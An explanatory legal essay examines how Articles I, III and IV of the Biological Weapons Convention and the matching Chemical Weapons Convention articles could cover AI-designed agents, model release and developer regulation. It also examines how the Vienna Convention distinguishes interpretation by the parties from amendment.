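# Interpretation or amendment: legal routes for bringing AI under the biological and chemical weapons conventions

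## What the biological and chemical weapons conventions prohibit

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban biological and chemical weapons worldwide. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has 189 states parties (states that have agreed to be bound by it), according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs web page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The CWC opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 states parties.

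Neither convention mentions artificial intelligence. Researchers now worry about AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories that scale up dangerous experiments, and chatbots that make it easier for untrained people to build weapons. States have three ways to settle how the conventions apply to such systems, all of which start from the same few articles. Interpretation is agreement on what a treaty's existing words mean, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the test for when such agreement counts. Amendment changes the treaty's text by the procedure the treaty lays down and binds the states that accept the change. A protocol is a separate treaty that supplements an existing one and binds only the states that join it.

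### The ban and its test of purpose

Under Article I of the BWC, each state party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two categories of items. The first is microbes, other biological agents and toxins (poisons that living organisms make) of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". The second is weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use those agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

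The CWC has a longer definition. Article II.1 counts three things as chemical weapons, "together or separately". The first is toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This exception holds only while the types and quantities fit those purposes. The second is munitions and devices designed to kill or harm through the toxicity of such chemicals. The third is equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. Article II.9 lists the purposes not prohibited: industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful ends; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

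The conventions ban biological agents and toxic chemicals unless the holder has them for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that suit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

The usual example is botulinum toxin, which is both the substance in Botox and one of the deadliest poisons in the world (Anshu Joshi, in Lele, ed., *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025). A vial in a clinic's refrigerator is lawful because the type and amount both suit the treatment of patients. A clinic that stored litres of the toxin could breach the ban, because no treatment needs that much. Toxin inside a bomb has no peaceful justification, so it breaches the ban, and the bomb breaches it separately as a weapon designed to use the toxin. According to a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, Iraq admitted open-air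 tests of botulinum toxin and other agents between 1988 and 1991, and declared that it had destroyed 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agent.

Toxins come under both conventions, since a toxin is also a chemical that harms through its action on life processes. The two tests differ slightly. The CWC's definition is explicitly based on intent. The BWC's clause on agents does not mention intent, although writers often describe it as intent-based too. It depends on whether an agent's type and quantity have a peaceful justification, which an outsider could in principle judge from a freezer and its records without knowing anyone's intentions.

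### Why purpose and not a list

The preference for purpose goes back to the failure of simpler ideas after the First World War. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, experts at the Washington naval conference of 1922 concluded that states could not restrict research that might discover new war gases, and that limits on manufacture would not work because peacetime industry used several of the existing gases too widely. Three years later, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting war gases. France welcomed the idea but wanted experts to separate chemicals with no use in war from those with both military and peaceful uses. Zanders (2015), in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, writes that the conference's military experts found that most of the substances were common industrial materials, and that making them differed very little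 from making pharmaceuticals. Delegates also feared that a trade ban would leave countries without a chemical industry defenceless. They abandoned the trade ban and instead prohibited the use of the gases in war, in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

In its *Report to the General Commission* (1932), a committee at the League of Nations disarmament conference declined to define chemical weapons by listing substances by composition, because the definition had to cover chemicals that nobody had yet discovered. It also declined to grade gases by how harmful they were, because the work would have been long and needed constant updating. The committee resolved that chemicals were weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them".

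The committee's resolutions dealt with use in war, and the Soviet delegation objected that they did not cover peacetime preparations. A British draft convention of March 1933 would have gone further by banning possession of substances suited exclusively to chemical warfare, and of substances with both peaceful and military uses if the holder intended to break the ban. The disarmament conference ended without a treaty, but a similar idea appeared in 1969, when Britain proposed a separate convention on biological weapons. Its draft prohibited agents "in types and quantities" that had no peaceful justification, according to NTI. Article I now uses nearly the same words.

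Chlorine illustrates the advantage of defining chemical weapons by purpose instead of by a list. Industry uses it widely, but armies also released it at Ypres in 1915. A list of banned chemicals would outlaw much ordinary manufacturing if it included chlorine, and would permit chlorine attacks if it didn't. The CWC avoids this problem by treating chlorine as a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it deliberately to harm or kill, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains in discussing the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The CWC bans such attacks even though chlorine is on none of its three lists of chemicals, called "schedules", which identify what governments should declare and inspectors should check.

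Some states would like such lists for the BWC. James Revill of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, in his chapter of the collection that Lele edited, cites a 2023 working paper in which Russia complained that the wording of Article I is open to various interpretations. Opponents answer that lists take years to negotiate and go out of date, and that a permitted amount means little for organisms that multiply, since a lawful culture could exceed its limit within hours. These are good reasons not to define weapons by a list, but they are weaker objections to a list that only guides inspections, which is how the CWC uses its schedules.

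The open definition also has drawbacks. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue that the BWC needs no new definition for AI, because a pathogen designed by an AI system is still a biological agent and comes under Article I if its makers have hostile purposes. This is hard to dispute on the texts. But the paper also concedes that hostile intent is difficult to prove and that states disagree about what the definition covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and in the BWC meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the convention does not cover insects at all. A test of purpose could not settle that dispute, which was about the meaning of "biological agents". The status of bioregulators, natural substances such as hormones that control processes in the body and can poison in large doses, is also unsettled. The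 World Health Organization treats them as toxins in the BWC's sense, but the states parties have never formally agreed that they are.

### What the words attach to

The table sets out what each convention covers, with the article in brackets.

| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | Biological agents and toxins without peaceful justification (I) | Toxic chemicals and precursors, except for purposes not prohibited (II.1, II.9) |
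| Hardware | Weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them (I) | Munitions and devices, and equipment specifically designed for use with them (II.1) |
| A state's own acts | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, retaining (I); transferring (III) | The same, plus use and military preparations for use (I.1(a)–(c)) |
| Help to others | Assisting, encouraging or inducing states, groups of states or international organisations (III) | Assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone (I.1(d)) |
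| Duties at home | Measures to prohibit and prevent (IV) | Prohibitions on persons, criminal law, a national authority (VII) |

Neither treaty's list of prohibited items mentions software, designs, data or knowledge. The closest term is "equipment", which both treaties cover only in connection with using the weapon. A program that controlled a spray tank for dispersing an agent might count as part of such equipment, but a model that proposes a new toxic molecule would not, because, like a chemistry textbook, it has no role in releasing anything.

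The conventions therefore apply to AI mainly through the verbs in their prohibitions. "Develop" covers work done before any weapon exists, so a government that used an AI system to design a pathogen for military use would breach Article I of the BWC, as it would if its scientists used any other tool. "Research" is not among the verbs. Negotiators have sometimes considered controlling know-how directly. The British draft of 1933, for example, would have forbidden states to instruct their armed forces in chemical or bacterial warfare. Neither convention has a clause specifically on instruction, though the CWC's ban on "military preparations" to use chemical weapons would cover much of it.

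### Helping others to get weapons

Companies develop most advanced AI systems, and the people who might misuse them need not work for any state. The articles on assistance are therefore important, and they differ between the two conventions more than summaries suggest.

Article III of the BWC contains two prohibitions. A state party must not transfer the items in Article I "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes individuals. It must also not assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them. UNODA's summary uses "anyone" for both prohibitions, which is wider than the treaty's wording. If a government supplied a capable AI model to a terrorist cell, the ban on transfer would not apply because the model is not an agent, toxin or delivery device. The ban on assistance would not apply either, at least on a literal reading, because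 the cell is not a state. Jozef Goldblat, an arms control scholar, took the article to cover groups and individuals as well. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an *Introductory Note* to the BWC for the UN's legal library, points instead to Resolution 1540, in which the UN Security Council obliged all states in 2004 to refrain from supporting non-state actors that seek such weapons.

The CWC has no such gap, because Article I.1(d) forbids a state party ever to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits to states parties. The words "in any way" are broad enough to cover software or advice, but they leave open how much the helper must know about the recipient's plans.

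Both articles bind states. A company that sells access to a chatbot is not a party to either treaty, so its conduct matters under them only through what its government did or failed to do. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes national export controls that already cover software and technology as well as materials and equipment. Those controls help carry out Article III, but they are national law and vary from country to country.

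### Duties at home

Article IV of the BWC obliges each state party, through its own constitutional procedures, to adopt the measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" the activities that Article I bans, on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The article does not list these measures, and each government decides what is necessary. Tuzmukhamedov gives export controls and criminal and administrative penalties as examples. A law that only punishes offenders afterwards does not meet the duty to "prevent", and a government could cite that duty as the basis for rules on AI developers, although the article does not specifically require them.

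Article VII of the CWC is more detailed. States parties must forbid people and companies on their territory to do anything the convention forbids to states, back the prohibition with criminal law, and extend that law to their own nationals abroad. They must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and inform the organisation of the laws and administrative measures they have adopted. The OPCW's records would therefore show if a member had reported nothing. The BWC's text has no equivalent reporting duty. Article VI of the CWC also requires states parties to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only purposes the convention does not prohibit.

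### Two very different institutions

The BWC has fifteen articles and is barely half as long as Article VIII of the CWC, which sets up the OPCW. Its only permanent staff are the four people of the Implementation Support Unit, who do mainly administrative work on about 2.1 million US dollars a year, by Revill's figures. The convention has no verification system, and an attempt to add one by protocol collapsed in 2001. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council.

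Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat carried out 241 inspections of industrial sites a year. All member states meet yearly in the Conference of the States Parties, which can make decisions on any matter within the convention's scope. Between these meetings, an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the work.

The BWC's members make joint statements on the treaty's meaning mainly at review conferences, which are held about every five years to examine how the treaty is working. If a dispute over Article III broke out a month after one of these conferences, a formal answer could take most of five years unless the parties called a special conference, as they did in 1994.

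## Four things a treaty body could say about AI

The four sentences below, ordered from modest to ambitious, illustrate what a conference of the states parties could adopt if it wanted to settle how these articles apply to AI. They are written in the style of a review conference's final declaration and are not taken from any government's proposal.

- Coverage statement: "The Conference reaffirms that Article I applies to every agent, toxin and weapon within its terms, whatever part artificial intelligence has played in its design, development or production."
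- Assistance statement: "The Conference declares that supplying an artificial intelligence system for use in making or acquiring a biological weapon is assistance within the meaning of Article III."
- Prevention statement: "The Conference affirms that the measures necessary under Article IV include regulation of those who develop artificial intelligence systems capable of aiding the activities that Article I prohibits."
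- Threshold statement: "States Parties shall presume that an artificial intelligence system exceeding the capability threshold in the annex has no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes."

The article numbers refer to the BWC. A version for the CWC would cite Articles I.1(d) and VII, and would include a presumption that a system above the threshold falls outside the "purposes not prohibited" listed in Article II.9.

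### Designs that nobody has made

*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis 2026) reports that in August 2026 US researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. This is an easy case under the coverage statement. The viruses are lawful because they are biological agents with a peaceful purpose, regardless of whether a model wrote their genomes.

The parties have already agreed to this in general terms. The final declaration of the 2006 review conference, reprinted in the BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), covers artificially created agents "regardless of their origin and method of production". It also applies Article I to developments "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention".

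A design that exists only as a computer file is a harder case. Article I prohibits developing agents "of types and in quantities" that lack a peaceful justification, and a file has no quantity. The better view is still that designing an agent is an early stage of developing it when the design is part of an effort to obtain a weapon. If development began only once a physical sample existed, "develop" would add little to "produce", the next verb in the list, which already covers making the sample. The same file can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on whether it is part of such an effort.

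Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, used an AI system called MegaSyn to design toxic molecules instead of medicines, and it generated more than 40,000 in six hours, according to Onzila Aziz's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* in Modern Diplomacy. The researchers wanted to demonstrate the danger and made none of the compounds, so the CWC permits their work as research. If a defence ministry had run the same search to choose a new nerve agent, it would have been developing a chemical weapon before anyone entered a laboratory. Inspectors would have had little chance of finding out, because they rely on governments' declarations and site visits, and Aziz points out that design work can happen on a computer anywhere.

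The gap between a design and a weapon affects how much danger the design poses, but it does not take designing outside the word "develop". A state that draws up plans for a bomb has been developing one even if it never builds it. In February 2024, 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste to rehearse a scientific advisory body for the BWC. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) records their view that AI tools produce digital outputs, which become biological material only with laboratories, production equipment and skilled staff. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* quotes the US National Academies to similar effect. The danger a design poses may change as laboratories hand more bench work to robots.

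Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans equipment "designed to use" biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, and that phrase excludes even an AI model that an army trained solely to invent pathogens. The word "equipment" is less of an obstacle, since it might extend to digital resources. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has published a panellist's recommendation to treat computing power as assistance under Article X, which provides for the peaceful exchange of equipment, materials and information. A government that accepted a wide meaning of "equipment" there would find it awkward to insist on a narrow one in Article I.

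Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, propose wording that would remove the obstacle. They add "digital systems, computer code" to the list of hardware and extend it to anything designed "to activate or enable the production or use" of agents for hostile purposes. They were thinking mainly of cyberattacks, such as a hacker altering an order at a DNA synthesis company so that its machine prints the code for a toxin. Their wording would also cover the army's model, but not an ordinary design model, because nobody built it for hostile purposes.

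### Help, knowledge and open release

Both conventions forbid a government from knowingly giving a design model to another country's weapons programme, because that assists the programme. Neither convention lists the kinds of assistance it covers, so AI counts like any other help. To that extent, the statement on assistance would restate existing law.

The harder question is how much the helper must know. "Encourage" and "induce" make little sense unless the helper has some idea of what the other party is doing, but a person can assist by accident. For complicity between states, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require knowledge of the circumstances. For individuals, the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, drafted a treaty that would make these acts international crimes. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention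 on the Prevention and Punishment* gives the example of a seller of material or expertise who "knowingly provides substantial assistance". It also cites Frans van Anraat, a Dutch national convicted in the Netherlands of complicity in war crimes for knowingly supplying chemicals for Iraq's weapons.

Van Anraat shipped particular goods to a particular buyer, whereas a chatbot company offers its service to the public. If "assist" required no knowledge, it would cover search engines too. The draft assistance statement leaves open what a supplier must know, because "for use in making" could refer to the supplier's purpose or the recipient's. A conference that adopted the statement would have to choose one reading or leave the dispute for later.

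Open release is the hardest case to fit under the wording. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, lets anyone copy and modify it. A brief by Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, notes that people can pass such models on pseudonymously and largely free of enforceable commitments. The publisher helps nobody in particular and knows nothing about most of the people who download the files, so publishing the weights is not assistance if the test is knowledge. A government that published weights knowing that a specific weapons programme was waiting for them would be harder to excuse.

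Both sides of an argument about open release could quote the 2006 declaration. In it, the parties read Article III as covering recipients at the "sub-national" level and called for controls so that relevant transfers go ahead "only when the intended use is for purposes not prohibited". Nobody can check the intended use of an anonymous download. But the parties also agreed that nobody should use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers of "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials". A state that favours open models would cite that sentence, which has the same standing as the call for controls.

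### Duties towards private developers

Article IV of the BWC already covers private companies, and in 2006 the parties set out some of the measures they expect. They called for laws that, where constitutions allow, also cover what "natural or legal persons" do abroad, and for training programmes for people with "the knowledge or capacity to modify such agents". They also encouraged codes of conduct. These measures concern people who have done nothing wrong, and some concern what people know rather than the materials they hold. They are the best support for the prevention statement in anything the parties have agreed.

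The text of Article IV is less helpful, because it requires states to prohibit and prevent only the activities in Article I, and assistance is in Article III. So if a company's model helps a stranger make a pathogen, Article IV directly concerns the stranger, and it concerns the company only because the government might need to regulate it to stop the stranger.

The CWC is firmer, because the criminal law that Article VII requires must also cover assistance. Member states should therefore already make it a crime for a company to knowingly equip a poisoner with an AI system. The prevention statement would add only a requirement to regulate before any offence occurs, for example through tests of new models or checks on customers.

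The statement might add little in practice, because Article IV lets each government decide what is "necessary". The Harvard Sussex commentary notes that New Zealand's maximum sentence was ten years for using biological weapons and life for using chemical ones. If one parliament can set such different penalties, 189 governments will differ more over what it means to regulate an AI developer. One might license models and another might publish a voluntary code, and both would claim to comply. Still, the statement would let other parties ask a government that had done nothing to explain why.

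### Capability and purpose

A treaty body might want to borrow the capability thresholds that AI companies set for their own models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a lower threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

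For a company, crossing a threshold is a reason to add safeguards and carry on, but under the threshold statement it would be a reason to presume that the system has no peaceful justification. A conference that copied Anthropic's lower threshold into its annex would apply that presumption to Opus 5.5, which programmers use to write software.

A design model's high capability gives an outsider almost no evidence of its owner's purpose. A defender of the threshold statement could argue that Article I already works by presumption, since a clinic with litres of botulinum toxin has something to explain, and that an excess of capability should be treated the same way as an excess of quantity. But a large quantity is evidence of purpose only because peaceful uses need so much less. There is no such difference with design models, because a better model is better for the vaccine designer too. Borkar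 and colleagues observe that the tools for defending against an AI-designed pathogen are the same ones that could create it.

The analogy works better with "types" than with quantities. A few abilities may have no peaceful use, and a model trained to rank pathogens by their suitability for attacking a city would be evidence of its makers' hostile intent. A threshold limited to such abilities would be close to the logic of Article I, but it would cover very few systems and none of the general-purpose models that the companies' thresholds concern. The conference would still have to apply to software a phrase that the treaty applies to agents and toxins. Tuzmukhamedov also points out that the BWC does not define "peaceful purposes" beyond a few examples, so the presumption would depend on a term of unclear scope.

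Uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can do without it, is also hard to measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Later models are much stronger, so the result doesn't show what a novice could do with a current one. The trial's design matters more here than its result, because uplift depends on who is being helped. A model might help a novice a lot and a state's own virologists not at all, or the reverse, so a trial with novices can't show how much a model would help the states to which the conventions are addressed.

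When BWC negotiators wanted numerical thresholds, they sought to put them in a separate treaty. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's 1999 draft of a verification protocol had headings for lists of agents, equipment and thresholds among its compliance measures. The headings were still in square brackets, which usually means that delegations had not agreed on the text. It also matters who would choose the level. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

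### Judging purpose by conduct

Bijl and colleagues, who would keep the BWC's definition as it is, propose inferring a facility's purpose from how it operates rather than from its capability. Assessors would score it from 1 to 4 on technical risk (for instance, holding dangerous agents without justification), executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and could then average the scores. A facility in Tier 4 would show strong circumstantial signs of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify an international investigation. Governments might accept a poor grade more readily than an accusation of misuse.

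Bad practice is not a reliable sign of bad intent, however. A disciplined weapons programme could have excellent containment, attentive managers and tidy records. If it scored 4 for technical risk and 4 for secrecy, but 1 for oversight and 1 for negligence, its average would be 2.5, halfway between the tier for probably peaceful laboratories with patchy standards and the tier for clear violations. A sloppy vaccine laboratory could get a worse score. Bijl and colleagues concede that the framework can blur the line between accidents and deliberate breaches. Outward signs have misled governments before. Lewis cites a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production.

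Other writers would change the test rather than find evidence for it. *A Dangerous Loophole (2021)*, a law article, argues for a new interpretation of Article I that would better address potentially deadly research. Borkar and colleagues want a "functional harm" principle, under which a technology's potential for disruption would trigger oversight. That resembles the threshold statement, but the technology would face scrutiny rather than a presumption of guilt.

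The two approaches could work together for AI. Questions about oversight, negligence and transparency apply to a computing centre as well as to a laboratory. For example, does the developer vet its customers, keep records and let outsiders audit them? A threshold could determine which developers have to answer, and their answers would be evidence of purpose. The CWC already uses its schedules in this way.

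### One model, four statements

Suppose a government funds and directs a national vaccine institute. The institute trains a biological design model, an AI system that proposes new proteins or genetic sequences, to predict how a virus might change and prepare vaccines in advance. It keeps the model for two years, then sends a copy to a partner institute abroad.

The coverage statement changes nothing during those two years, because the institute holds no prohibited agent and its purpose is prophylactic. If its staff grow some of the predicted variants to test a vaccine, Article I applies to the type and quantity of those cultures, as it would if they had found the variants in a patient.

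The assistance statement matters only once the copy leaves the country, and its effect then depends on the partner. If the partner makes vaccines, Article X encourages the exchange. If the partner works for a military programme and the sender knows it, the sender's government has breached Article III, whether or not any conference has mentioned AI. The statement would make a difference in the cases between these, where the sender had suspicions and did not ask, but its wording is vaguest for those cases. If the partner is a private company that passes the model to a terrorist group, the CWC's ban on assistance covers the case for toxins, but the BWC's ban, read literally, does not cover it at all.

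The prevention statement would have little effect on the institute, which the government already controls. It would matter for a private firm that trained the same model with its own money, because the government would have to decide what rules the firm should follow before training such a model or selling it abroad.

Suppose the model passes the capability threshold on the day its training ends. From then on, the other parties presume that it has no peaceful justification, even though the institute has only worked on vaccines. If the institute's research records are enough to rebut the presumption, the threshold has only added paperwork. If they are not, the government has to give up its best vaccine tool. The copy abroad has the same capability, so the same presumption applies whether it is used in a children's hospital or a weapons laboratory, although the general purpose criterion exists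 to distinguish those two cases.

### How far each statement goes

The same sentence can be a restatement under one convention and a stretch under the other.

| Statement | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Restates Article I | Restates Articles I and II |
| Assistance | Restates Article III for knowing help to states; stretches it for private groups and open release | Restates Article I.1(d) for knowing help to anyone; stretches it for open release |
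| Prevention | Stretches Article IV by fixing one "necessary" measure | Restates Article VII for companies that knowingly assist; stretches it for regulation before any offence |
| Threshold | Adds a duty | Adds a duty |

The prevention entries depend on how the sentence is worded. If it named licensing or testing instead of "regulation", it would add a duty under either treaty. The law of treaties determines how far parties can go by agreeing on a treaty's meaning before they need to amend it.

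### Whether to say anything

A statement that a convention covers AI would make the law clearer. The chair of a BWC working group warned delegates in August 2026 that a gap may open between AI's abilities in biology and states' collective ability to govern them, according to CBW Events, which reports on the meetings. Officials who draft national laws and lawyers who advise AI companies would find it easier to cite a sentence about AI than to argue from "other fields of science". States can agree on such a sentence even when they agree on little else. In the talks on autonomous weapons, they have reached consensus that international humanitarian law applies to those weapons, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists among the core principles settled there. But after more than ten years, the main question in those talks is still whether the weapons need new regulation. A statement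 on AI might likewise win everyone's agreement and lead to no further action.

The usual argument against declaring that Article I applies to AI is that somebody may infer that it did not apply before, or that it does not apply to the next technology until a conference names it. The BWC's record makes this less worrying. The fourth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document*, of 1996, named genetic engineering and genome studies, among other fields, as areas to which Article I applies, but not AI. In 2006 the parties adopted the general phrase about other relevant fields of science, so an argument that Article I excludes AI because the 1996 document did not name it would now fail.

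A failed proposal is the more serious risk. Review conferences adopt declarations by consensus, so one government could, for reasons unrelated to AI, block a statement that a convention covers it. A defence ministry's lawyer could then cite the failure as evidence that the parties had never agreed on coverage. Sponsors can reduce this risk by using "reaffirms" and inserting "including artificial intelligence" after the general phrase of 2006. If an objector has those three words struck out, the general phrase, which already covers AI, will remain.

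## How the law of treaties separates interpretation from amendment

If everyone agrees, a conference can settle within hours what a treaty already means. Changing what the treaty requires can take years, because governments have to accept the change one by one and many need their parliament's approval. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the rules for telling the two apart.

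The Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation also apply to all states as customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. They therefore cover the BWC, which took effect before the Convention did, and states that never ratified the Convention, such as the United States. The International Law Commission (2018), a body of experts that drafts and clarifies international law for the UN, confirms the rules' customary status in thirteen conclusions on what happens when the parties agree on a treaty's meaning after concluding it. The final text is in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). The Assembly only took note of the conclusions, which does not make them law, but they rest on decades of court decisions.

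### Reading a treaty under Article 31

Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty's words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context is the rest of the treaty, including its preamble, plus any agreement the parties made when they concluded it. The argument that "develop" in Article I of the BWC covers a pathogen design on a computer draws on ordinary usage and on the neighbouring verb "produce", which is part of the context. The treaty's purpose, according to its preamble, is to exclude completely the possibility that anyone will use biological agents as weapons. This also supports the argument, because a ban that began only with a physical sample would serve that purpose less well.

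Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take into account (a) any subsequent agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty, (b) any subsequent practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement on its meaning, and (c) relevant rules of international law that apply between them. Article 31(4) gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one.

Article 32 adds supplementary means of interpretation, such as the drafting records. An interpreter may always use them to confirm a reading, but may rely on them to settle the meaning only if applying Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result.

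The International Law Commission describes interpretation as "a single combined operation", so the order of these steps does not rank them. Neither the text nor a later agreement between the parties automatically overrides the other. If all 189 parties to the BWC declared that "develop" covers computer files, a court would have to weigh their declaration along with everything else. It would have little trouble following the declaration, because the treaty's words and purpose support that reading.

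### What counts as agreement

A subsequent agreement is a common act, such as a joint declaration or an exchange of letters. Subsequent practice consists of separate acts in applying the treaty, such as laws, court rulings and official statements, which together establish that the parties agree on its meaning. A tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement distinguished the two in 2008, in a claim by Canadian cattle producers against the United States. The United States argued that separate actions by the three member governments amounted to a subsequent agreement. The tribunal found too little evidence of that, but accepted the same actions as subsequent practice that established the governments' agreement.

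Both kinds of evidence require the agreement of all the parties. An agreement between only some of them, or practice that others dispute, is a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, which an interpreter may consult but does not have to.

The agreement need not be legally binding. Article 31(3) only requires interpreters to take it into account, and the Commission's 1966 draft required practice to establish an "understanding", which the Vienna conference changed to "agreement" only for drafting reasons. So a conference declaration can affect what the treaty means in law even if governments regard it as politically binding, meaning that they expect each other to keep it but have not taken on a legal obligation. That effect has limits. In *Renco v. Peru*, an investment tribunal accepted that it had to take account of any agreement between the two governments on their treaty's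 meaning, but held that interpretation remained its own task.

The agreement also has to be about the treaty's meaning or application. Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal found that an immigration booklet drawing on the "common view" of British and Chinese officials did not interpret the Sino-British Joint Declaration, because that was not the booklet's purpose. By the same reasoning, a declaration in which BWC members noted the challenges of AI would not interpret the BWC. A list of suggestions provides little interpretation. The parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty agreed on options for funding the regulation of tobacco products, including taxes and licence fees. No party has to adopt any of them, but by listing them the parties implied that each is compatible with the treaty.

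Conflicting positions rule out an agreement. In an arbitration over Germany's external debts, one side cited letters from several government agencies as evidence of a tacit understanding, but the Bank of England had expressed a different view, and the tribunal found no understanding. However, the Commission points out that parties may apply a treaty differently because they agree that it leaves them some discretion. If governments regulated AI developers in different ways under Article IV of the BWC, this would not prove that they disagreed about the article. It would not support the prevention statement either, because it would suggest that each government regards the choice of measures as its own.

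Once the parties have agreed on an interpretation, they can replace it with a new agreement, but a single government normally cannot undo it by changing its mind, because good faith protects the expectations that the agreement created.

### When silence counts

Under conclusion 10, a party's silence may count as acceptance of other parties' practice "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The phrase comes from the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, decided in 1962. A treaty had set the border between Siam, now Thailand, and French Indochina along a watershed, but a French map put the temple on the French side. Siam did not object within a reasonable time, and the court held that it had accepted the line on the map.

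Courts do not find such acceptance easily. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes, held that a government does not accept a foreign court's ruling merely by having access to it. It also allowed that silence could count when a government had taken part in a forum where others' practice was discussed. The BWC and the CWC easily satisfy that condition because their members meet regularly. If one delegation told a meeting that its government applies Article I to AI-designed agents and nobody replied, the silence would be weak evidence of a shared reading, since delegates let many statements pass.

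Governments have even less need to respond to expert reports. In *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999), a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River, the ICJ held that a government's failure to respond to a joint expert commission's report on the facts did not amount to agreement, because both sides had treated the experts' work as preparation for a political decision. A report on AI by scientific advisers to either convention would probably have the same standing until the member states took it up.

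### What gives an agreement weight

Under conclusion 9, the weight of an agreement depends on how clear and specific it is, and the weight of practice also depends on whether and how the parties repeat it. The European Court of Human Rights applied something like this standard in *Chapman v. the United Kingdom*, a case about a Roma woman who wanted to live in a caravan on her own land. The court saw an emerging consensus among European states on protecting minorities' way of life, but found it not "sufficiently concrete" to guide its decision.

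This is the best legal argument for a coverage statement that names AI instead of relying on the general 2006 phrase about other relevant fields of science.

An agreement can also lose weight if the parties do not carry it out or later apply the treaty in conflicting ways, because an interpreter may then conclude that they never meant the agreement as an interpretation.

Failed negotiations are harder to assess, and courts have treated them in different ways. In *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005), an investor argued that a general clause in an investment treaty between Bulgaria and Cyprus let it use the more generous arbitration rules in Bulgaria's other treaties. In 1998, the two governments had tried and failed to revise their treaty's dispute rules. The tribunal inferred that they had not believed the clause already gave investors access to those other rules. A failed AI proposal is risky for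 the BWC because it could similarly be read as evidence that the parties did not believe the convention already covered AI.

The arbitrators in the *Beagle Channel* dispute between Argentina and Chile reached the opposite conclusion: failed negotiations could "hardly have any permanent effect" on what a treaty means. The two rulings are compatible if the effect of failed negotiations depends on what the negotiators were trying to do. Bulgaria and Cyprus were trying to change their text, which implied that it fell short. A failed proposal to *reaffirm* that Article I covers AI would not imply this, because its sponsors would have said from the start that the article already did.

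### Decisions by conferences of the parties

Conclusion 11 deals with conferences of states parties, which are meetings where the parties to a treaty review or implement it. A decision by such a conference can be a subsequent agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance" on the treaty's meaning, regardless of its form or the procedure used to adopt it.

The BWC is one of the main examples in the Commission's commentary. The commentary cites the "additional understandings and agreements" that the review conferences have adopted by consensus, particularly the 1991 understanding that Article I covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. The review conferences can therefore produce legally relevant interpretations, but the Commission does not claim that all their understandings qualify. It warns that parties often intend their decisions to have no particular legal significance.

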